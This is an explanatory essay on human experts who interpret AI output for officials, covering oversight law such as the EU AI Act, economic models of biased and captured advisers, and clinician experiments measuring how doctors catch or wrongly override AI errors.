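# Human interpreters between advanced AI and the officials who act on its advice

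## The interpreter between the AI and the official

Officials often act on advice from AI systems that they cannot judge for themselves, because the advice is too technical, comes too fast or lies outside their training. In these cases, an expert such as an intelligence analyst, weather forecaster, clinician or scientific adviser usually acts as an interpreter between the AI system and the official. The interpreter judges the system's output and explains it to the official, who acts on what the interpreter says. Governments rely on the interpreter to keep a human in control of the outcome. Sometimes the interpreter only passes on the system's answer, as apparently happened in a 2026 incident involving a Chinese ship. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US forces prepared to intercept the ship because an analyst's chatbot had misidentified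 its cargo.

Rulers have long relied on expert advisers, who can usually redo, or at least follow, the work behind their advice. Advanced AI changes this when its output is superhuman, meaning more accurate than the best available human experts could produce on that task, or beyond their unaided reach. An interpreter who vouches for such output is vouching for something no person could have produced alone. Much of what researchers know about the interpreter's role comes from weaker systems, so judging which findings still apply takes some care.

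### One alert, followed down the chain

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital runs software that reads patients' records and estimates who is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At three in the morning it raises an alert for a woman recovering from surgery. The interpreter is a nurse who watches the alerts for the whole building. The nurse opens the record, forms a view and telephones the decision-maker, the doctor on the ward, who chooses whether to start antibiotics.

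Errors and omissions can enter at each step. The score may rest on a bad input, such as a blood result filed under the wrong name, and a nurse who trusts the score accepts the error too. Or the score may be sound but need a caveat, because the developers tested the software on general wards and surgery alone can raise a patient's temperature and white-cell count. The nurse knows this, but she has half a minute on the phone and tells the doctor only that the system has flagged the patient for sepsis, which sounds more certain than anything on the screen. Or the nurse has seen a dozen false alarms that week, so she tells the doctor that the patient looks fine and leaves out the score. She may well be right, but she has replaced the software's assessment with her own without the doctor knowing. The advice has also lost its provenance, the record of where a claim came from, including which parts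 an AI produced.

Two rates describe how well the nurse does. Her catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that she corrects. Her wrongful override rate is the share of its correct answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Suppose the software is right about 900 patients in 1,000, and the nurse has a catch rate of 40 percent and a wrongful override rate of 5 percent. She then corrects 40 errors and introduces 45, and the hospital ends up with 895 right answers, five fewer than if it had followed the software blindly. More generally, if the AI is right with probability *a*, and the interpreter has catch rate *c* and wrongful override rate *w*, the accuracy after the interpreter has done her work is

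*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and she raises it only if *c*/*w* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). For an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, her catch rate has to be more than 9 times her wrongful override rate; at 99 percent, more than 99 times. The better the machine, the more rarely an interpreter can afford to be wrong in disagreeing with it. The formula does count every error as equally bad, which no hospital would: a missed sepsis can kill, and an unneeded course of antibiotics usually does not. A nurse who lowers the overall accuracy can still be worth having if she catches the right errors.

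### Who explains, who can reject and who decides

Much depends on the nurse's powers. In one hospital she is only an explainer, who adds what she knows while every alert still reaches the doctor. In another she is a gatekeeper, who may also reject an alert, and then the doctor never hears of it. Very often there is no nurse in between, and the alert goes straight to a deciding clinician, who both interprets it and decides on treatment.

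*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual taxonomy of human oversight: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes in exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This taxonomy sorts people by their distance from the machine and has no obvious place for an interpreter, who doesn't approve or stop decisions, even though the decision may depend on what she says.

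Experiments on medical AI mostly study the deciding clinician, because an experiment with one person and one screen is simple to run. Some of their findings should also hold for explainers and gatekeepers, since all three weigh a machine's output against their own reading of the case. Other findings transfer less easily. An explainer's doubt protects the patient only if she notices the error, conveys it clearly and persuades the doctor to act on it. If each of those happens 80 percent of the time, the explainer stops about half of the errors. A catch rate measured in deciding clinicians therefore probably overstates how many errors an explainer would stop, unless she has more time or knows the system better than they did, which is the reason for employing her. If a gatekeeper wrongly rejects an alert, nobody downstream sees it, so nobody can restore it. Incentives also differ, because a deciding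 clinician is responsible for what happens to the patient, while an interpreter is responsible for a report and may care more about how it reads to the person receiving it.

An explainer without power can also end up being there only for show. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, gives an example. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received grades below their teachers' predictions. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

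### Bias, lost skill and capture

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. The nurse can show it by following a wrong alert (an error of commission) or by missing a sick patient because no alert appeared (an error of omission). Under-reliance means giving the output less weight than its record deserves. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), a law article, treats this as "algorithm aversion", a preference for inferior human decisions over superior algorithmic ones. The causes it lists include a moral distaste for judgment by machine and a belief that certain experts know things no algorithm could use.

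Both definitions depend on how much trust the output deserves, so agreement with the output is not enough to show bias. The EDPS arguably overlooks this when it discusses a tool that police in Durham, in northern England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the score, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. It may have been, but officers would also have frequently followed a very accurate tool. Only a comparison with what the suspects went on to do could distinguish the two situations.

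Deskilling is losing the ability to do or judge a task unaided after working with automation. A trainee who starts with automation may never acquire the ability. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted this among the "ironies of automation" in 1983, because the operator whose job is to step in when the machine fails gets little practice at doing so.

Capture is a failure of motive in which an interpreter's reports come to serve the AI's supplier, the decision-maker's wishes or the interpreter's own position instead of accuracy. An analyst whose unit depends on a vendor's tool has a reason to speak well of it, and an adviser who knows which answer the minister wants has a reason to find it in the output. Interpreters can distort their reports without lying, just by putting a little less effort into unwelcome caveats.

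All of these threaten meaningful oversight, a phrase that laws and guidelines often use but seldom define. The EDPS takes it to mean active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a procedural formality. A useful, more specific test for a chain with an interpreter is whether the people in it catch detectable AI errors before anyone acts, and whether the decision-maker knows what the advice is based on. The test is limited to detectable errors because some errors in superhuman output may be impossible for any human to find, and it would be unreasonable to blame people in the chain for missing those.

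Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for the overseer, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises as causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a problem), self-control (not being exhausted or drunk) and fitting intentions (wanting to do the job properly). Ofqual's advisers lacked causal power. A deskilled interpreter lacks epistemic access, and a captured one lacks fitting intentions. Automation bias doesn't fit neatly into the list, because a biased overseer can have the power, knowledge and good intentions and still not check the AI's advice.

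### When anyone can check the answer

How much damage these failures do depends on whether anybody can find out that the AI was wrong, and when.

An interpreter can immediately check some answers without understanding how the AI system found them. If the system produces two factors of an enormous number, for example, anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm that they are correct. A superhuman result of this kind is no harder to verify than an ordinary one, but the check doesn't show whether somebody asked the right question.

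Other answers can be checked only after the event. A forecaster can't confirm tonight that it will rain tomorrow, but after several hundred forecasts she knows the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days to which it gave a 70 percent chance. The sepsis alert can also be checked later, but less reliably. Laboratory results arrive a day or two afterward, and by then the doctor's treatment has made the evidence harder to interpret, since a patient who received antibiotics and recovered may never have had sepsis.

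The answers to some questions can never be checked. Nobody will learn whether a foreign government would have backed down under a different threat, or whether a defendant the judge kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. Questions about how much privacy to give up for how much safety have no factual answer.

This division runs through all the evidence on interpreters, because a researcher can calculate a catch rate only with an answer key. Experiments therefore overwhelmingly use tasks with known answers, while officials often need an interpreter most on questions without them. A record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another, so an AI's excellent results on checkable questions give little reason to trust it on uncheckable ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems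 answering expert-level science questions while failing at simpler-looking tasks such as counting the objects in an image. Systems have improved a great deal since that assessment in February 2026, but the same caution still applies.

People assigned to check an AI's work may also lack the time to do it. Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI model that had graded student tests. The participants had a sample solution and 20 minutes to review 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

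### Article 14 and the reliance on human oversight

Institutions rely on the role regardless. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes human oversight as the safeguard every regulatory regime depends on. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that keeping a human in the loop is fast becoming the default answer in American public-sector policy, from the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence to state legislation. The arrangement is attractive because the agency gets the machine's speed and the citizen still has a person to hold responsible.

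The most developed legal version is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it (which the law calls automation bias), interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

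In the hospital chain, the article covers the nurse's first task well but hardly covers her second. It lists interpreting and overriding the output, but doesn't address how an overseer passes a caveat on to someone else who makes the decision. Its treatment of automation bias is also limited, since a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that the duty falls on the provider, while much of the bias comes from design and from the setting where people use the system. They also expect a duty to enable "awareness" to be hard to enforce.

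As of December 2026 these requirements do not yet apply, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III, which include those for employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review places medical devices in the product group, so a sepsis alert that counts as a medical device would come under the later date. Its obligations might also be lighter, because the Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already protects people equally well, according to Knowledge Centre Data & Society's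 *EU AI Act timeline*.

### Green's review of oversight policies

Rules like these assume that the overseers can do the job. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's Ford School, tested that assumption against the research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which a law journal published in 2022. He surveyed 41 such policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions based "solely" on automation. Some require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Others require "meaningful" human input, with added conditions such as understanding the system and not relying on it too heavily.

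Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide this oversight, because they follow bad advice, discount good advice and lose the skills they need to tell the difference, and because judging a prediction can be harder than making one. Second, if the oversight does not work, requiring it gives the public a false sense of security, makes faulty algorithms look legitimate, and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for harm onto the person who signed. He has since added a more mundane reason why oversight may fail, which the Ford School (2025) quotes from the Financial Times: overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

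The review is stronger on the policies than on human performance. Green read the 41 policies himself, but for human performance he relied on other researchers' experiments, which used systems much weaker than today's. The review supports the claim that governments wrote these rules without evidence that they work, but it does not establish that oversight must fail everywhere. Superhuman output could both help and hinder oversight, because its errors are rarer but harder to spot where no immediate check exists.

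Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show empirical support for any human oversight it planned. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency and replaces thousands of hurried judgments with a single slow one. An interpreter would still have to explain the system to the reviewing body, and could be biased or captured like any other.

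Johannes Walter (2023) builds on Green's argument to criticise the draft AI Act. He concludes that regulators should use human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that case. He overstates the problem when he says the Act gives no consideration to human error in supervision, since Article 14 names automation bias, but his demand for case-by-case proof still holds without that claim. Faas and colleagues are more hopeful and try to improve the overseer's job with interfaces that make the role clear and give experts something worthwhile to contribute. Their workshops collected what participants said they needed, but did not test whether the resulting designs help overseers catch more errors.

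*Nirvana AI Governance* approaches the issue from the other side, arguing that an AI's imperfection is not a reason for human oversight, because humans are imperfect too and the fair comparison is between the two as they really are. Green could accept that point. Oddly, a footnote in the article cites him as finding that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which is the assumption he set out to attack.

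*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) raises the objection that Green's evidence affects least. It argues that some government decisions trade one value against another, and that these choices need democratic legitimacy, which no technical system can provide, however capable it is. An AI that appeared to settle them would hide a political choice behind apparent neutrality, so it should clarify what officials are deciding. The human's role in such a choice is to be accountable for it, so a low rate of catching the AI's errors is no reason to hand the choice to the AI.

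## What theory predicts when an expert stands between source and decision-maker

In the notation of the sepsis example, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the interpreter's catch rate and *w* her wrongful override rate, she changes overall accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

Suppose an interpreter catches 40 percent of the AI's errors. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, she raises accuracy only if she overrides fewer than about 2.1 percent of its correct answers. With an AI that is right 99 percent of the time, the limit is about 0.4 percent, or one correct answer in 250.

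In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right, not counting those that replace one wrong answer with another. The nurse in the sepsis example wrongly overrode 5 percent of correct answers. Working with a system that is 99 percent accurate, she would correct 4 errors in 1,000 cases and introduce about 50. A doctor who knows only that she disagrees with the software should therefore trust the software, which is about 12 times as likely to be right. Where the correct answers eventually become known, an agency can check whether its interpreters meet this condition, provided it keeps both the AI's original answers and the interpreters'.

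### When a rare catastrophe justifies the interpreter

Errors differ in cost, so let *K* be the harm she prevents by correcting an AI error and *L* the harm she does by overriding a correct answer. She is worth having if

(1 − *a*)*cK* > *awL*

For the nurse beside the 99 percent accurate system, *K* has to be more than 12 times *L*.

That ratio is an average, and the case for keeping an interpreter often depends on a single terrible error. Suppose the AI gives 10,000 answers and gets 100 wrong, of which 99 are ordinary errors and one is a catastrophe. An interpreter who catches 40 percent of both kinds, and wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct answers, removes about 40 ordinary errors and adds 495. The agency ends up with about 455 more ordinary errors but has a 40 percent chance of stopping the catastrophe. The interpreter therefore reduces expected harm if the catastrophe is more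 than about 1,140 times as bad as an ordinary error. A false missile warning could easily be that much worse, though a wrong school grade probably wouldn't be.

If she would catch only 10 percent of catastrophic errors, the catastrophe has to be about 4,550 times as bad. This catch rate is the one an agency is least likely to know, because such errors are too rare to count. The agency would have to estimate it from drills with planted errors, which might be easier to spot than real ones.

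It may be easier to reduce the harm from the interpreter's mistakes than to reduce their number. Suppose her doubt only triggers a second look, which settles the case correctly and does a fiftieth as much harm as an ordinary error. Then 495 needless doubts do about as much harm as 10 ordinary errors, and she outweighs that by catching 40, even when the calculation includes no catastrophes.

All these calculations hold the catch rate fixed as the AI improves, which is probably too optimistic. Developers are likely to fix the most noticeable errors first, leaving ones that are harder to see. If the catch rate falls to 10 percent by the time the AI is 99 percent accurate, the interpreter will lower overall accuracy if she overrides more than one correct answer in 1,000. Researchers could test this by measuring how often the same interpreters catch errors and override correct answers on successive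 versions of a system.

### Why a biased adviser reports in broad categories

The arithmetic assumes that the interpreter's mistakes are honest. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced economists' standard model of an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and wants something slightly different. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture illustrates the model with the risk of a military conflict and how much a government spends on it.

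Suppose a threat level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. An analyst knows the level, and a minister wants to match spending to it. The analyst wants the minister to spend as though the level were 5 points higher. The analyst can report any level without penalty, and the minister can't check the report.

Exact reports then become uninformative. If the minister believed them, an analyst who saw 40 would report 45. The minister can work this out and subtracts 5, so the analyst adds 10, and so on. Broad categories can still be informative, because exaggerating by a whole category would move spending further than the analyst wants. If the minister will respond with either 30 or 73, an analyst who sees 40 and would like 45 does better by telling the truth, because 30 is closer to 45 than 73 is.

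The bias also fixes how wide the categories must be, as Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, shows for losses that grow with the square of the error. The minister responds to each category with its midpoint. An analyst who sees a figure exactly on the boundary between two categories must be indifferent between the two responses, or the boundary would move. Call the edges of two neighbouring categories *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the bias *b*. The analyst on the boundary wants *t*₁ + *b*, which must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

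*t*₁ + *b* = ½[(*t*₀ + *t*₁)/2 + (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2]

This rearranges to

*t*₂ − *t*₁ = (*t*₁ − *t*₀) + 4*b*

so each category is wider than the one below it by four times the bias.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a bias of 5 points is 1/20, and each category is wider than the one below it by 1/5 of the scale. Three categories fit, with widths of 2/15, 1/3 and 8/15. Four do not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the others would need 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5 of the scale. The analyst can therefore send at most three distinct messages. Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, gives the general rule that *N* messages are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1, where *b* is the bias.

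The minister takes "low" to mean a threat from 0 to about 13, "moderate" to mean one up to about 47, and "high" to mean anything above that, so the analyst describes threats of 50 and 95 with the same word. The minister's typical (root-mean-square) error is nearly 13 points. If the minister let the analyst set the spending, the error would always be 5 points, the size of the analyst's bias. An official can therefore have good reason to rubber-stamp even a slightly biased expert's recommendations, in which case the expert is making the decision.

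The analyst gains nothing from this, because the minister corrects for her bias on average. Wolitzky shows that both of them prefer the arrangement that conveys the most information. They can also do worse than three messages if the minister expects empty talk and ignores it, since the analyst then has no reason to say anything useful. More information could get through if she committed in advance to a reporting rule, perhaps one derived from data on when disclosure helps.

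People seem to be somewhat more honest than the model assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found in laboratory experiments that less information passed as the two sides' interests diverged, and that average payoffs were close to the model's prediction. But receivers learned more from the senders' messages than the model predicts. Career concerns may put more pressure on an adviser than laboratory payments put on a subject, so it would be risky to count on the same honesty in a ministry.

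The model's assumption that the adviser knows the truth is the one that fits an AI source least well. An analyst who can't tell whether a superhuman estimate is right might say "high" out of ignorance rather than strategy. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving interpreters identical AI output and varying what they stand to gain. Strategic vagueness should increase with the interpreter's stake and be greatest at the end of the scale she leans towards, while vagueness from ignorance should increase with the uncertainty in the estimate.

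A more capable source or adviser may not help the official. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theory of advice between bureaucrats and political leaders, concludes that more competent advisers give less informative advice in a wide class of cases. If that extends to an interpreter who relies on a superhuman system, an agency can't assume that upgrading the AI will leave its officials better informed.

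### What a further link in the chain does

An AI's advice passes through at least two steps, from the AI to the interpreter and from the interpreter to the official. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, extend Crawford and Sobel's model to chains in which everyone may want to influence the final decision. As long as nobody randomises, adding an intermediary can't improve the information that reaches the decision-maker, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference.

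An example in the supplementary appendix by Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2011) illustrates that how much information an intermediary destroys depends on the size of her bias. On the 100-point scale, a source with a bias of 10 can credibly distinguish threats below 30 from those above, and the official responds with 15 or 65. If the message goes through an intermediary with a bias of 80, "low" leads her to expect a threat of 15 and want a response of 95. She therefore passes on "high" every time, and the official learns nothing.

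An intermediary with a bias of 20 would pass on both messages faithfully, because on hearing "low" she wants 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65. Her bias does the official no additional harm until it exceeds 25, at which point the official loses the only distinction the source could make.

Ambrus and colleagues then restore the lost message by having two of the strongly biased intermediaries report in parallel. If their reports conflict, the official assumes that the threat is zero and spends nothing. Both intermediaries hate that outcome, so neither gains by lying alone. The EU similarly requires two people to confirm a biometric match separately. But the method works only if the official reacts drastically to any disagreement. Honest experts will sometimes disagree about superhuman AI output, and this official would treat them as liars. The two intermediaries could also agree to lie together.

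An intermediary can improve communication by sometimes altering messages at random. In an example calculated with the appendix's formulas, a source with an upward bias of 30 points can tell the official nothing directly. With an interpreter who has a downward bias of 10 points, the source reports whether the threat is below 20 ("low") or above it ("high"). The interpreter passes on every "low" report but randomly changes three in eight "high" reports to "low". The official responds to "low" with 40 and to "high" with 60. Because "low" now reduces the official's response less, the source is willing to report it. The interpreter's involvement reduces the official's typical error only slightly, from about 29 points to 27.

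Nobody has to randomise deliberately for this to work. Ambrus and colleagues show that slight uncertainty about the interpreter's bias produces nearly the same behaviour. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proves that whatever the gap in preferences between expert and official, some self-interested mediator would serve the official as well as the best neutral one. The proof doesn't show how a ministry could recruit such a person, but the results give a reason to put a sceptic between an official and a supplier that oversells its product.

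The predicted benefits of a sceptical interpreter depend on a source that adapts to its audience, and many AI systems don't. Sepsis software with a fixed threshold raises the same alerts whether or not the nurse is sceptical, so if she marks some of them down at random, the doctor only loses information. But the supplier can change the threshold in the next version. If the theory applies to suppliers, later versions should exaggerate less at hospitals with sceptical interpreters. Comparing these hospitals with ones that keep the old version would test this.

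*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) models a chain of intermediaries who can each conceal what they receive, as when information passes from a junior official up to a president. If the final choice has only two options, a few pivotal intermediaries determine how much information reaches the decision-maker, however many others there are. A ministry worried about its AI advice might therefore gain much more from changing who holds one particular post than from adding another layer of review.

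### Capture by the supplier

These models take the interpreter's bias as given. Jean Tirole's model of collusion, published in 1986, explains one way she might acquire it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, the working paper) has a principal at the top, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sees the agent's work better than the principal can and reports on it. For an AI system, the principal is the agency or official, the supervisor is the interpreter, and the agent is most naturally the supplier.

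In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the engineer gets a fixed salary and side deals are impossible, he has no reason to lie. The employer then learns everything he knows for the price of his salary, and can cut the worker's pay when there are many faults. If side deals are possible, that pay cut gives the worker a reason to offer the engineer something for undercounting. Making the engineer's pay depend on the count doesn't help, because the two will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total and split it. The employer then can't get the information at any price and might as well not hire an engineer.

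Tirole expects most of these hidden transfers to be non-monetary. An AI supplier could offer early access to new models, technical help or the prospect of a job. If a $2 million renewal depends on the interpreter's report, the supplier can gain from any favour that costs it less than that. The agency could reward the interpreter for critical reports, but then it would get criticism whether or not the system deserved it.

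The bleak result depends on the employer seeing only that the parts arrived. Tirole notes that if some later outcome reflects the parts' quality, the employer can tie the supervisor's reward to it. Interpreters should therefore be easier to capture on questions that nobody can check. Failed forecasts will expose a forecaster who praises a poor weather model, but an analyst who praises a poor model of a foreign leader's intentions may never be found out.

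Tirole draws evidence for such coalitions from the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers and managers struggled to learn what went on in the workshops. The studies support the general idea, though a foreman who shares a shop floor with his workers is closer to them than most interpreters are to a software company. Tirole also argues that long relationships make coalitions easier to sustain, which would help explain why governments rotate civil servants. But an interpreter who moves on every two years has less time to learn how an AI system fails.

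The supplier may not need the interpreter to lie if she agrees not to check the AI's output. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish a deal to misreport the result of a check from a deal not to check at all. They find that the principal can ignore the second kind if supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. Supervision of superhuman output probably doesn't meet that condition, because checking it is expensive and often inconclusive. An interpreter who doesn't check also leaves no false statement for an auditor to find.

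An agency can still learn something from an interpreter who always favours AI. She would call any system good enough, so that judgement is no use to the agency, but she may compare two systems honestly. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The value of each good, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller just says which good is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer is better off too. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better because he earns the same from either sale. The interpreter's comparison stops being reliable if one of the two suppliers has been doing her favours.

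Unlike the agent in Tirole's model, an AI system usually can't strike a bargain with the person who reports on it. When an agency runs an openly available model on its own computers, there may also be no supplier with a stake in the report. But the interpreter can have a stake even without a bargain, because she would be sorry to lose a tool that saves her ten hours a week. To test for capture, an agency could plant known faults in a system and compare the reports of interpreters who depend on it, or on its supplier, with the reports of those who don't. If Tirole is right, the gap between the two groups' reports should widen as a contract comes up for renewal.

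### Capture by the decision-maker

An interpreter may also slant her report to suit the person who receives it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces this to subjective performance evaluation. An employer who wants careful work has to reward it, but without an objective measure he can only compare the worker's findings with his own opinion. The worker therefore has a reason to move her findings towards what she thinks he believes. The employer might do better to drop the incentive pay and accept less effort in return for more honesty.

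A small calculation shows how this could affect AI advice. Suppose an official's hunches on yes-or-no questions are right 70 percent of the time, the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. An interpreter who reports the AI's answer honestly will contradict the official in 32 percent of cases, and the AI will be right in 89 percent of those. Improving the AI's accuracy to 99 percent would only reduce the contradictions to about 30 percent of cases, because most of them come from the official's errors.

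If the interpreter gives in to the official every time, the accuracy of her reports falls to 70 percent, and he may not notice. Agreement from an honest interpreter relaying the 95 percent accurate AI would justify being about 98 percent sure. He could therefore feel 98 percent sure while being right 70 percent of the time, and would have been better calibrated with no advice.

Monitoring the interpreter may only move the problem, because a reviewer who grades her reports by his own opinion gives her a second person to please. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, warn that directly monitoring supervisors' decisions can create yes men, which is one reason firms fall back on bureaucratic rules.

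An expert may tilt her advice even when she and the official want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who can also choose none. The adviser shares the decision-maker's preferences, except that she ignores the value of choosing none. When that option is moderately attractive, she favours projects that look better, even if both of them would gain from a different one. Superhuman advice seems especially prone to this problem, because the best plan may look odd to anyone who can't follow the reasoning. An interpreter who expects the official to reject that plan and do nothing has a reason to recommend a second-best plan that sounds sensible.

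In Prendergast's model, the employer can judge the worker only against his own opinion. An agency that uses an AI can also compare an interpreter's report with the system's stored output and, for some questions, with what happened later. Scoring interpreters on what happened should make them defer less to the official's opinion, whereas scoring them on agreement with the AI would make them defer to the AI instead and reward automation bias. A direct test is to tell a random half of the interpreters what the official thinks before they report. If their reports move towards his view, and move less when outcomes determine their score, Prendergast's explanation is probably right.

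### The interpreter's interest in being indispensable

The interpreter also has interests of her own, even when no supplier or minister is influencing her. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. An official who can't read the AI's output keeps the formal authority but may hand much of the real authority to the interpreter. In their theory, real authority encourages initiative, so an interpreter whose advice counts has more reason to learn the system properly, but the official loses some control.

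An interpreter with such power has reason to protect it. She could keep her explanations obscure, exaggerate how hard the output is to read, or argue against giving officials direct access to it. Dutch police officers who explain crime predictions to their colleagues have a role roughly like this interpreter's.

The interpreter also has to look useful, which gets harder as the AI improves. If she catches 40 percent of the errors of a 99 percent accurate system, she makes one good correction in every 250 cases. In the other 249, the official sees her agree with the AI and may wonder why he employs her. She could object more often to look useful, but she breaks even at about one wrongful override per 250 correct answers, so a few objections made for show would be enough to make her add more errors than she removes.

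This argument assumes that the official can't get an explanation elsewhere, and chatbots have made that doubtful. An official who asks the AI for an explanation depends less on the interpreter, though he may also lose the one person who would have noticed that the explanation was wrong. Agencies could look at how often the interpreter overrides the AI when her post comes under threat, such as during a round of cuts or when officials get their own access to the AI. If she overrides it more often and a smaller share of her overrides turn out to be right, she is probably defending her job. If overrides rise but the share holds steady, she may just be checking more carefully.

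Counting interpreters' objections without judging their merit would not reveal much. An interpreter who is close to the supplier objects too little and one who fears for her job objects too much, so a unit with both problems could produce a normal number of objections.

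## Experiments on clinicians given correct and incorrect AI advice

Medicine has many cases with known answers, so much of the controlled evidence on how experts treat AI advice comes from clinicians. In a typical experiment, clinicians diagnose written cases, or vignettes, with suggestions from an AI that is sometimes wrong. Almost all of these clinicians make the decisions themselves.

The newest trials use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In them, doctors too often follow incorrect advice and reject correct advice, sometimes within the same half-hour session.

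### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult the usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations on three vignettes. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

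Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on a rubric covering diagnoses, evidence and next steps, while those whose recommendations included some errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. The second group also received sound advice on three vignettes, so the effect of the errors themselves was probably about twice as large. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its top diagnosis was correct in only about 62 percent of the vignettes with flawed advice.

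The trial shows that flawed advice leads to worse diagnoses than sound advice, but not how much of the gap is automation bias, because no group worked without AI. Even a physician who ignored every planted error would have lacked the sound advice that the control group received on those vignettes. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped.

### Catch and override rates in dermatology

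Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the missing-baseline problem by collecting two answers to every question. Each of 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The physician first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system named CORA with the textbook and guideline passages it cited, and could keep or change the original answer. CORA made the errors in its answers itself, without the researchers inserting any.

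The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent with CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse, so CORA looks like a good tool for doctors.

The result is less encouraging as a test of oversight. The published counts are enough to calculate both rates that matter for an interpreter. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians gave the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34 percent. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians gave a wrong answer in 67 of those, a wrongful override rate of 10 percent. Their catch rate was therefore about 3 times their wrongful override rate, but the break-even formula requires 7 times for an AI this accurate. Accepting all of CORA's answers would have produced 36 more correct answers than the physicians gave with its help.

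The same physicians erred in both directions at almost the same rate. When they were right at first and CORA was wrong, they gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35 percent). When they were wrong at first and CORA was right, they failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of 171 cases (36 percent). They therefore showed no general tendency to trust or distrust CORA. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they deferred nearly twice as often when CORA was right as when it was wrong. But when only one of the two was right at first, it was CORA 78 percent of the time, so the physicians would have been right more often in these cases if they had always accepted its answer.

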